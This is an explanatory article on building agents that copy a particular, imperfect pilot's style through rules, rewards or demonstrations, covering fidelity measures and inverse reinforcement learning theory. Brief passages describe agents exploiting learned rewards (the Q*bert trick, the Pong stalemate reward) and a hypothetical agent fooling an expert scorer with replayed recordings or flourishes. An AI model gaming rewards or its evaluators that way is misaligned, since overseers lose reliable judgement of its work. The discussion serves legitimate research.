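# Reproducing a particular, imperfect style of behaviour with rules, reward functions or demonstrations

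## What it means to copy a pilot's style, and why the style need not be optimal

In artificial intelligence and simulation, imitating a style of behaviour means building an agent that acts as a particular person or group did, including their habits and mistakes. In most research on artificial agents, the goal is instead to perform the task as well as possible, and a method that does this well can be poor at copying anyone.

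A museum, game studio or air force might ask for a simulated opponent that flies like one named fighter pilot of a past war. Flight simulators set in the First World War have offered duels with famous aces for decades. Air forces also fill training exercises with computer-generated forces, which are simulated aircraft or units that software controls. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, report that these aircraft tend to act predictably and unrealistically, so instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand. A flawless opponent would still be unrealistic, because even experienced pilots make mistakes in real combat, and trainees have to learn to exploit them.

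### Policies, rewards and styles

An agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A *reward function* is a formula that scores each step of behaviour, for instance one point for a hit scored and minus one for a hit received. *Reinforcement learning* searches, largely by trial and error, for an *optimal policy*, meaning one with the highest expected total score. Which policy is optimal depends on the reward function, so the best policy for shooting aircraft down may be a terrible one for bringing your own aircraft home.

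*Style* means the regularities, including habits and errors, that distinguish how one person or group does a task from how others do it. *Fidelity* is how closely an agent's behaviour matches the target's, which is separate from how well the agent performs. A faithful copy of a mediocre pilot has to lose often, so an agent that wins every fight can have almost no fidelity. Evidence about the target comes from demonstrations or from a subject-matter expert. *Demonstrations* are recordings of situations and the actions that the pilot, or a stand-in, took in them. A *subject-matter expert* is a person with practical knowledge of the task who supplies rules, judgements or demonstrations.

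Style and policy do not correspond one to one. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on style in video games, Lin (2025) points out that two players with different preferences may act identically when the situation leaves only one reasonable move. Conversely, agents trained with the same algorithm on the same reward can act differently because training started from different random values. One person can also have several styles and switch between them, so a pilot's first and last months at the front may need separate models.

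### Why the pilot may not fly optimally

A reward for winning fights leaves out the pilot's other aims. Gorton and colleagues mention fuel and other resources, risk, and sparing use of sensors to avoid detection, and these can conflict with each other. A pilot low on fuel breaks off a fight he would probably have won. One with orders to protect bombers lets a damaged enemy go and returns to the formation. Doctrine may forbid following an opponent below a certain height, and a pilot who wants to survive the war may refuse any fight that starts on even terms.

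The pilot also saw only part of the sky. Suppose he turns away from a lone aircraft because he suspects others are waiting in the cloud above it, and there are none. Someone who replays the fight with every aircraft's position on the screen will call this a mistake, though it was a reasonable decision given what he could see.

The pilot's aircraft and reactions also had limits. The engine of early Spitfires cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, so pilots often rolled upside down before diving after a Messerschmitt. The roll wastes a second in a simulated aircraft without that fault. A person also needs time to notice and decide, so he does well to start a turn early and leave a margin that a computer would not need. Designers of human-like game agents therefore build such limits in. Lin gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which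 worked under human-like caps on reaction time and actions per minute.

A pilot's style can also include habits and errors. He may keep rolling before every dive out of habit, even after moving to an aircraft whose better engine makes the roll unnecessary. He may also make the error of opening fire, in his excitement, far beyond the range at which he knows he can hit.

Breaking off to save fuel may well be optimal for another reward, one that counts fuel and the flight home, and an optimiser given that reward will break off too. Firing out of range in excitement is not optimal for any sensible reward, since nobody wants the result. A reward that gives one point for doing whatever the pilot did makes every behaviour optimal, including blunders, but it explains nothing and gives no guidance in situations the pilot never met. Behaviour caused by partial information and slow reactions falls somewhere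 between. It may be the best anyone could manage under those limits, and a fair comparison requires an optimiser with the same limits. Often nobody can tell which case applies. A pilot may always break left out of bad habit, because his aircraft turns better that way, or because he has a stiff neck.

Lin's formal definition of playstyle treats style as the pursuit of a private aim. It describes the environment in the standard way, by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the observations the agent receives. The agent has four components: a set of belief states; a function τ that gives the belief the agent expects to hold after an action; an interpretation function that turns observations into beliefs; and a preference function PF(b′, b), which scores a possible next belief b′ from the standpoint of the present belief b. The agent takes the action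 with the highest expected PF(b′, b). Lin requires preferences to be coherent only from one standpoint at a time, an assumption called playstyle consistency, so the agent does not need a single ranking of everything that could happen.

This covers the fuel, the orders, the imagined enemies in the cloud and even a misjudged distance, which it treats as a false belief. It does not easily account for a slip of the hand, or for a pilot who in the same state of belief attacks on one day and breaks off on the next, because a maximum selects the same action every time unless two actions tie. This gap matters when the aim is to copy a pilot's style. In *Learning to Imitate a Fighter Pilot*, a set of conference slides on an attempt to build such an agent, Mannor (2011) lists randomness among the features of combat flight and adds that pilots do not use a pre-specified policy.

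### A target who can no longer fly

A living pilot can fly another fifty fights in a simulator and answer questions afterwards, but a pilot of a past war has left only patchy records: combat reports, claims of victories, letters and perhaps a memoir. These were written after landing and rarely give the position of the controls from second to second. They also contain less about fights the pilot declined than about fights he won.

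Lin distinguishes between differences in process and differences in outcome. Two agents differ in process if they choose differently when they observe the same thing, while a difference in outcome shows up only in summaries such as scores or win rates. Historical records hold mostly outcomes. Neither kind of difference implies the other, since two pilots with equal tallies may have flown quite differently, and two with the same policy can have unequal tallies if one met weaker opponents.

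A serving pilot or a historian can fill some of the gaps by describing what the original pilot would have done, or by flying a simulator as he supposedly flew. The result is a model of the expert's idea of the pilot, and experts can be unreliable even about their own field. Mannor asked an expert to describe combat manoeuvres in words and found that the descriptions were inaccurate and left many parameters unspecified.

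### One decision, and a trap in measuring it

Suppose good records exist for one kind of situation, a neutral position in which neither aircraft has the advantage. Pressing the attack wins 60% of the time, and disengaging to return later on better terms wins 50% of the time. The pilot presses in 70% of these positions. An optimiser rewarded for winning always presses, so its win rate is 0.60. The pilot's win rate is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57, which is three fewer wins per hundred positions.

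When models are scored by how often they match a fresh batch of the pilot's recorded choices, an optimiser that never disengages scores higher than a model that copies the pilot's odds exactly. The optimiser predicts "press" every time and is right 70% of the time. The other model presses at random with probability 0.7. It agrees with the pilot when both press (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and when both disengage (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so it matches only 58% of the time.

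A model that presses with probability q agrees with this pilot, who presses 70% of the time, at a rate of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. Agreement is therefore highest, at 70%, when the model always presses. If the pilot faced the same positions again with no memory of them, he would match his own earlier choices 58% of the time.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by scoring each model on its most likely action instead of one drawn at random. The faithful copy then also answers "press" and gets 70%, but this only ties it with the optimiser, and the test still doesn't measure how well either model reproduces the 30% of cases in which the pilot turned away. Matching separates the two models better when the pilot's usual choice differs from the optimal one. If he had disengaged 70% of the time, the optimiser would have matched him only 30% of the time.

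Two assumptions in the example may be wrong. The first is that the pilot chooses at random. He may have pressed exactly when the sun was behind him, in which case a model given the sun's position could match him every time, and the 58% reflects its absence from the records. The second is that the win rates stay fixed. Opponents who knew that he always pressed would prepare for it, so some of the wins he seems to give up by disengaging may be what he must give up to stay hard to predict.

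### Measuring fidelity

Exact action matching remains the simplest measure, and it can be very informative. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. with rewards for progress and winning, plus bonuses that pushed some of them towards killing enemies or collecting coins. The coin collector won 85.5% of 1,000 unseen levels with ten tries at each. But in situations taken from 95 human recordings, the agents' most likely action matched the human's only about 1.5% of the time, averaged over the three styles. Agents trained to imitate human recordings reached about 40%. Arimura and colleagues warn that exact matching may give too little credit to a different action that a person could plausibly have taken.

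A raw percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from each other. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulating users of desktop software. It predicted 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions exactly, against 53.7% for an ordinary computer-use agent told to act like a user. For whole sequences of actions, the paper divides the average distance between agent and human by the average distance between one human and another. A value of 1 means that the agent differs from people about as much as they differ from each other. The same division, applied to the pilot's repeated choices, gives 0.42/0.42 = 1 for the faithful copy and 0.30/0.42, or about 0.71, for the optimiser. A value below 1 can therefore indicate that the model is more regular than its target.

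Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all actions x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when Q gives zero probability to an action that has positive probability under P, as happens when P is this pilot and Q is the always-press model. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the optimiser's divergence from the pilot is about 0.17 and the faithful copy's is 0. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

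A related method scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gives probability q to the choice the pilot makes 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0.7, when the model's probability matches the pilot's actual rate. For its models of human players, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports both how often the model's top choice matched the person's move and the log probability the model gave to the person's move.

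Overall frequencies can mislead too. A copy that presses 70% of the time at random has the same totals as a pilot who presses only with the sun behind him, and any opponent would soon notice the difference. The comparison has to hold the situation fixed, and Lin's Playstyle Distance does this in three steps:

1. A neural network sorts game screens into about a million discrete states (2²⁰), grouping screens that look alike and call for similar decisions.
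2. Only states that both players reached at least twice count. In each such state s the method computes W₂(π_A(· | s), π_B(· | s)), the Wasserstein distance (of order 2) between the actions player A took there and the actions player B took there.
3. The method averages these distances, weighting each state by how often it occurred, once with A's frequencies and once with B's, and takes the mean of the two.

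Such a distance also allows an identification test, in which the task is to pick who produced an unlabelled recording from a set of candidates. In the racing simulator TORCS, Lin's measure identified the correct one of 25 programmed driving styles 69.7% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. With six human drivers in another racing game, its accuracy ranged from 93% to nearly 100%, depending on the aspect of driving. However, those drivers had been told to keep their styles distinct, and pilots in a real squadron would not be.

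Lin also tested identification on 20 Atari agents, produced by training each of four learning algorithms five times, and accuracy ranged from about 80% to 99% depending on the game. Runs of the same algorithm differed only in their random seed, so the reward and the learning method together had not determined the style. Identifying an agent as a particular pilot shows only that it is closer to that pilot than to the others in the comparison, so a crude caricature would pass as a good copy if the others were badly chosen.

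The remaining measure is blind judgement, in which people watch behaviour without knowing its source. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) describes a test in which 22 evaluators mistook the most convincing agent for a human in 43% of trials, and the reinforcement learning agents without the paper's additions in 13% to 25%. An earlier study with 19 evaluators, *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), found that they were most easily fooled in a pen-manipulation task, where the visible differences between agent and human were slight.

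These evaluators also judged whether something looked human, which is much easier than judging whether it looks like one particular man. For a historical pilot, the judges would have to know the records and the aircraft. They should not be the experts who helped build the agent, because those experts would approve behaviour that matched their own theory of him.

The Mario experiment shows that an agent can resemble human players in general without reproducing a particular player's style. The agents that learned only from recordings scored best on action matching and overall action frequencies, but they barely showed the runner, killer and collector styles because the recordings did not separate those styles clearly.

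### Three ways to build the copy

The oldest way to copy a pilot's style is to write the behaviour by hand. According to Gorton and colleagues, developers get knowledge from subject-matter experts, turn it into a conceptual model, and then program the model as a script of rules, such as a decision tree. The work is slow, and knowledge can get lost at each step. But it needs no recordings, which is an advantage when copying a historical pilot. If an expert believes that the pilot pressed in 70% of neutral positions, a programmer can code that directly with a random draw. Writing thousands of such rules is much harder. Mannor notes that pilots train for three to five years and that there are many manoeuvres to consider.

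A designer can also write the pilot's aims into a reward function and let reinforcement learning find the behaviour. This suits the parts of a style that follow from aims, such as caution about fuel, and it can produce sensible behaviour in situations nobody listed. A reward for winning alone produces an opponent that always presses the attack. Mannor, whose agent got a reward only at the end of a fight, turned to an expert for extra reward signals and found it hard to arrive at a consistent reward function. Mannor's slide lists randomisation and risk aversion as particular difficulties. Whether any reward can produce a 70/30 split between two actions without making them equally good is a separate problem.

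Learning from examples avoids having to explain the style. In *behavioural cloning*, a program learns from demonstrations to predict the pilot's action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that the pilot could have been pursuing. Both methods pick up the pilot's habits if there is enough data. Estimating the pilot's 70% from a hundred recorded neutral positions gives a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with about fourteen from ten positions. Mannor's attempt to extract manoeuvres from flight recordings without an expert's labels failed because the flying was too varied. Clones also suffer from compounding error, in which small copying mistakes lead to situations the recordings never covered. For a pilot of a past war, most of the demonstrations would have to come from a stand-in flying a simulator, and the program would learn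 the stand-in's habits as well as the pilot's.

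## What a reward function can and cannot say about an imperfect style

If the pilot always takes the same action π(s) in a given situation s, a reward of 1 for taking that action and 0 for any other makes his behaviour optimal. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can get, and an agent that departs from π in a situation it meets gets less.

This reward only restates the policy, because the designer must already know what the pilot would do in every situation to fill in the ones and zeros. Inverse reinforcement learning began with the hope of finding a shorter description. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, as writing that the reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, the aim "keep enough fuel to get home"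 determines what to do in thousands of situations, including ones nobody recorded.

A reward function can also specify too little to single out a style. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal, because every policy then earns the same total. Ng and Russell avoided this by requiring the demonstrator's total reward to exceed every alternative's by a margin. This treats the demonstrator as clearly the best, which is an odd assumption about a pilot whose mistakes are part of the style to be reproduced.

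### Rewards for a 70/30 split

The pilot in the running example presses the attack in 70% of neutral positions and disengages in the rest. Suppose the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation. Let Q(press) and Q(disengage) be the expected total reward after each action if the agent acts optimally from then on. An agent that presses with probability q then has an expected total reward of q·Q(press) + (1 − q)·Q(disengage).

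That is a straight line in q, so its highest point lies at q = 0 or q = 1 unless the two values are equal, in which case every q does equally well. A 70/30 split can therefore be optimal only when every other split is too. A designer could set the values equal, but nothing would make the learning algorithm stop at 0.7, and an error of a thousandth in either value would produce an agent that always presses or never does.

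Many reinforcement learning algorithms remove this difficulty by adding a bonus for unpredictability, though mainly to keep the agent exploring. The *entropy* of a policy in situation s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions a. It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. The agent maximises reward plus α times entropy, where the designer chooses the positive number α.

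Now let the reward be r(s, a) = α log π(a|s), where π is the pilot's policy. An agent that chooses actions with probabilities p(a|s) expects, in each situation,

Σ p(a|s) · α log π(a|s) − α Σ p(a|s) log p(a|s) = −α · KL(p ‖ π).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the agent's total over a whole flight is at most zero, and it reaches zero only if the agent matches the pilot's probabilities in every situation it meets. With natural logarithms and α = 0.1, pressing earns −0.036 and disengaging earns −0.120:

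| Agent | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | −0.036 | 0 | −0.036 |
| Presses 70% of the time | −0.061 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Presses 50% of the time | −0.078 | 0.069 | −0.009 |

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy give every action a nonzero probability. Ruling out an action that the pilot never took would therefore require a reward of minus infinity.

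The logarithms still only restate the policy, and they are one of infinitely many rewards compatible with it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the rewards compatible with a policy π are exactly those of the form f(s) + α log π(a|s) − γ·E[f(s′)]. Here f is any function of the situation (within mild technical limits), s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Each step subtracts the expected, discounted value of f that the next step adds, so over a flight the f terms cancel, except for the value of f at the start, which no policy can change.

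All these rewards therefore lead to the same flying in the aircraft that produced the data. An aircraft that climbs or turns differently leads to different next situations, so the terms no longer cancel and each f can lead to a different way of flying. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous situations and actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that under certain conditions, optimal behaviour in two sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant, as summarised in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Records of the same pilot in two quite different aircraft would be much more useful than twice as many records from one.

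Inconsistency even helps here. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that a policy which always takes the best action shows only which action is best, while a suitably random policy also shows how much better it is than the others. The pilot's 70% is informative in this way only if how often he chooses each action depends on its value.

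### Styles that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which does not depend on earlier steps. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of sequences of situations and actions. For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them.

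One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state includes only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always up, always down, always left, always right) better than all the others.

A fight with two passes shows why. Suppose the pilot breaks left both times or right both times but never mixes the two, and that the first break doesn't affect the position at the second pass. The reward function assigns four values, one for each direction at each pass. Left-left and right-right together use each value once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two consistent patterns therefore have the same combined score as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

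The designer can fix this by adding the previous break to the description of the situation and rewarding the agent for repeating it. But a style may depend on the last ten minutes, or on what happened to the pilot's wingman last week. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history partly because learning from them gets much harder as the history grows.

They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. In a separate grid world, they wanted an agent that was very cautious about staying away from a fire. The usual reward, plus one for the goal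 and minus one for the fire, did not quite reproduce that caution, but a reward from their algorithm did.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This bears directly on moving a pilot between aircraft. These results concern policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, so they don't apply to the pilot's 70/30 split.

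### Three pilots with the same record

A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so he takes better actions more often than worse ones. At a temperature near zero he almost always picks the best action, and at a very high temperature he picks almost evenly among all the actions. An agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α follows the same formula, with α as the temperature.

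If the pilot values only winning, his odds of pressing in a neutral position are exp(0.10/T) to 1, where T is his temperature, because pressing wins 60% of these positions and disengaging wins 50%. His odds in the records are 7 to 3, so T = 0.10/ln(7/3), or about 0.118. We will call a pilot with this reward and temperature the noisy pilot.

A pilot who is indifferent between pressing and disengaging would leave the same record. He makes no errors, but values a safe escape at 0.1 of a win, so disengaging is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to him, the same as pressing. He picks at random and happens to press 70% of the time. The record also fits a pilot who presses 70% of the time out of habit, whatever the odds.

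Then the squadron gets a slower aircraft that cannot break away cleanly, and disengaging now wins only 30% of the time.

| Pilot | Presses in the old aircraft | Presses in the new aircraft | Win rate in the new aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 70% | 93% | 58% |
| Indifferent | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| Habitual | 70% | 70% | 51% |

An explanation can also combine a temperature with a bonus. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational pilot has temperature T and a bonus b for disengaging. His log-odds of pressing are (0.10 − b)/T in the old aircraft and (0.30 − b)/T in the new one. The first must equal 0.847 to match the old aircraft's records, so the second must be 0.847 + 0.2/T. By choosing T and setting b to match, a modeller can get any rate between 70% and 100% in the new aircraft while still fitting those records.

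Over ten fights in the new aircraft, the habitual pilot would have only about a 3% chance of pressing in all ten, and the noisy pilot about a 47% chance. Ten presses out of ten would therefore be strong evidence against habit, but would hardly distinguish the noisy pilot from the indifferent one.

*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the demonstrator makes the same kind of error as the noisy pilot. In its common form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as hits, fuel left and height lost. The method treats a flight's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and adjusts the weights until the model's average features match the demonstrator's. If winning is the only feature, the method recovers the noisy pilot's behaviour. If the designer adds a feature for disengaging, the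 records of this one position are no longer enough to determine both weights.

### Whether behaviour can separate aims from errors

The ambiguity extends well beyond the three pilots. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair of a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

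Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return π. The pilot might want to win, to have a quiet life or to crash, and for each of these aims some planner would make him fly exactly as he did.

If (p, R) fits the pilot, so does (−p, −R), where −p behaves under any reward as p would under its negative. A pilot who wants to win and is fairly good at it flies exactly like one who wants to lose and is fairly bad at losing. Both pairs predict the same behaviour in every aircraft and every fight, so further observation cannot show which is correct.

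One might hope that the simplest explanation would turn out to be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and they consider three degenerate explanations:

- The pilot has a fixed habit and wants nothing.
- He maximises his immediate reward perfectly, and that reward is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.
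- He minimises his immediate reward perfectly, and that reward is the negative of the one just given.

Given any explanation that fits, including the true one, a few instructions can apply its planner to its reward to produce the policy, and a few more can build each degenerate explanation from that policy. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits. A realistic account should be longer, because it also has to record how badly the pilot misjudges range, how much excitement worsens the error and in which situations. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the negated pair either, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length.

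The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as rational. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is one character long.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Few historians would dispute "He wanted to survive the war", for example, and that assumption already rules out many explanations of his behaviour.

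The theorem is also less of a problem for copying than for Armstrong and Mindermann's goal of finding out what people want so that machines can pursue it. A machine that optimised the negated reward would deliberately lose every fight, but a copy that combined the negated reward with the negated planner would fly just like the pilot. The choice between explanations matters for copying when they fit the same records but predict different behaviour in the new aircraft.

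### Adding assumptions or evidence

The usual assumption is that errors are random and that worse ones are rarer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a case where this fails. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. Students regularly underestimate how long papers take, and a model of random error cannot represent that consistent bias. Under the same model, a pilot who always opens fire too far out would wrongly appear to prefer shooting from a distance.

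*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways the model of error can be wrong. The person may not choose as the model assumes, or the model may be too limited to fit the person's choices. In the first case the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the one the person has, and the mismatch may not be visible in the output.

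Assuming the wrong temperature is a fairly mild mistake. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert whose temperature differs from the assumed one behaves like an expert with the assumed temperature and a rescaled reward. The expert's shortfall under the original reward then grows with the square of the mismatch. Rescaling can be harmless, as it is for the noisy pilot. If a modeller assumes a temperature of 0.236, twice the right value, the method infers that the pilot values winning twice as much as he does, but the prediction for the new aircraft is still 93%.

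The prediction changes if the modeller fixes the value of a win at 1 and infers a bonus for disengaging. With the doubled temperature, the modeller then infers that the pilot values disengaging at −0.1 of a win, and the prediction falls to about 84%. The paper's theory does not cover perfectly consistent experts, because it relies on random variation to identify the reward.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of the rationality coefficient, which is one divided by the temperature, on simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed demonstrator was less rational than the real one. Slightly underestimating rationality was generally safer than overestimating it, so a modeller with few combat reports should probably assume a rather erratic pilot.

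Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data. They simulated 12 demonstrators on random grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and trained a neural network to act as the planner. One version first studied 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned:

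| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that he is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn his planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrator's biases helped, but the neural planner was inaccurate. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1% and the neural planner about 87%, so the loss from approximation was roughly as large as the gain from learning the biases.

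The version trained from scratch learned almost worthless rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. Yet when the walls of the grid moved, it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the version that started from an optimal planner. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64%, and 63% of the short-sighted demonstrator's, against 56%. A model can therefore copy behaviour well even if its learned reward is meaningless, at least when the new situations resemble the old ones.

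Evidence from outside the fights can also narrow the choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learning from it how behaviour relates to reward. For a pilot, these tasks could be gunnery exercises with a published scoring rule, because any gap between his shooting and the best shooting under that rule would have to come from him. When a demonstrator has overlooked part of a task, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for new demonstrations that attend to that part, and assumes that the demonstrator takes more care over it the second time. An instructor could similarly ask a stand-in to fly again while watching his fuel.

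Some errors are evidence of what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a different prize on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize he prefers, so his behaviour doesn't reveal his preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize he likes better.

### Copying the pilot or surpassing him

Much of this research treats a demonstrator's mistakes as an obstacle to finding out what he meant to do. Brown and colleagues write that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning seldom does much better than the demonstrator, which they call a "critical flaw". This limitation could be an advantage for someone who wants a faithful copy of a mediocre pilot.

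T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to score each situation so that better demonstrations get higher totals. For two demonstrations i and j with totals Jᵢ and Jⱼ, the model gives j a probability of exp(Jⱼ)/(exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)) of being better, and training raises the probability of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then maximises the learned score, which can produce behaviour far beyond anything in the demonstrations.

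T-REX was given 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, and it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. In Q\*bert it scored over 32,000, compared with 800, because the agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge. No demonstration contained that trick, so the agent was a poor copy of the demonstrators even though it played far better than they did.

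The ranking doesn't have to be based on skill, though. Brown and colleagues let the demonstrator rank by any method, so an expert could in principle rank recordings by how closely they resemble the pilot. This would produce a reward for resemblance, but without an entropy bonus it still couldn't keep an agent at a 70/30 split.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a view of people that seems to fit the pilot better. It adopts Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, which holds that people facing hard decisions settle for what is good enough. A novice may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as nothing breaks. The method trains the agent to beat each demonstration on every measure at once, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, without trying to learn the novice's threshold. Whoever accepted the demonstration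 should then accept the agent's landing too.

This method would smooth out the pilot's jerks, so the flying would be acceptable but still different from the pilot's. The method's experiments do show how much an agent trained on a single learned reward can differ in behaviour from the people it learned from. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than in the demonstrations.

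### Scoring, copying and inferring

An expert can help train an agent by scoring what it does, providing examples for it to copy, or providing examples from which a program infers a reward. Each method has weaknesses, even when the expert is more capable than the agent and judges well.

Scoring works if the expert knows at least as much as the agent about whether an action was right. But the agent's choice may depend on things the expert cannot see. For example, it might ignore its opponent and replay the stick movements from one of the pilot's recorded fights, which the expert would notice only by comparing the flight with every recording. An agent may also exploit the expert's misjudgements, perhaps by adding a flourish that he associates with the pilot. Designers could also train the agent to explain its choices, but the two goals would conflict whenever an honest explanation lowered the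 score.

Copying depends on the agent being able to do what the demonstrator does. If the pilot hits with quick snap shots and the agent's aim is worse, an agent that copies him will fire quickly and miss. It would do better to wait for a steadier shot, but the pilot never did that, so the agent has no example to learn from. The pilot could fly more simply for the agent's benefit, but that is hard to do well and would spoil the recordings as evidence of his style. In adversarial imitation, a second network tries to tell the copy from the original, and it can miss the same hidden differences as a human judge.

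It is hard to infer rewards for situations the demonstrator avoided, because good demonstrations contain little evidence about them. If a pilot always came home with plenty of fuel, his flights don't show how much he would have risked for one more victory. An interviewer could ask him if he were still alive, but the program would then need a model of how his answers relate to his aims.

An inferred reward also replaces the expert's scoring, and it can introduce errors of its own. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games with no clear winner. The agent trained on it lost by two points on average, though this was still better than the best demonstration, which lost by six.

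## Fighter opponents written by hand from expert knowledge

Programmers have traditionally written by hand the rules that control how computer-generated forces behave. In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on opponents for air combat training, Toubman (2020) divides the work between a training specialist, a subject-matter expert and a programmer.

### From the expert to the program

1. The training specialist decides what trainees should learn and writes a specification of the opponent's behaviour. If they need to practise evading long-range missiles, it may state only that the opponent fires long-range missiles.
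2. The subject-matter expert adds details about the real forces, such as which missile the opponent uses and how it manoeuvres before and after firing.
3. The programmer turns the specification into a program that selects the aircraft's actions from what it observes.
4. All three test the result. The specialist checks that it serves the training, the expert compares it with real behaviour, and the programmer finds out whether he understood the specification.

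Knowledge can get lost between the expert and the program. In one of Toubman's examples, the specification calls for a patrol, but the simulator only lets a program set the aircraft's height and heading. The programmer has to translate the patrol into a sequence of heights and headings, and may not know what sequence the expert would consider sensible. Experts also struggle to list in advance how an opponent should react to everything it might meet. As a result, Toubman notes, the programmer often has to add behaviour that the specification left out, after the final tests show that it is missing. If the tests don't reveal the gap, the opponent will respond badly or not at all when it needs that behaviour.

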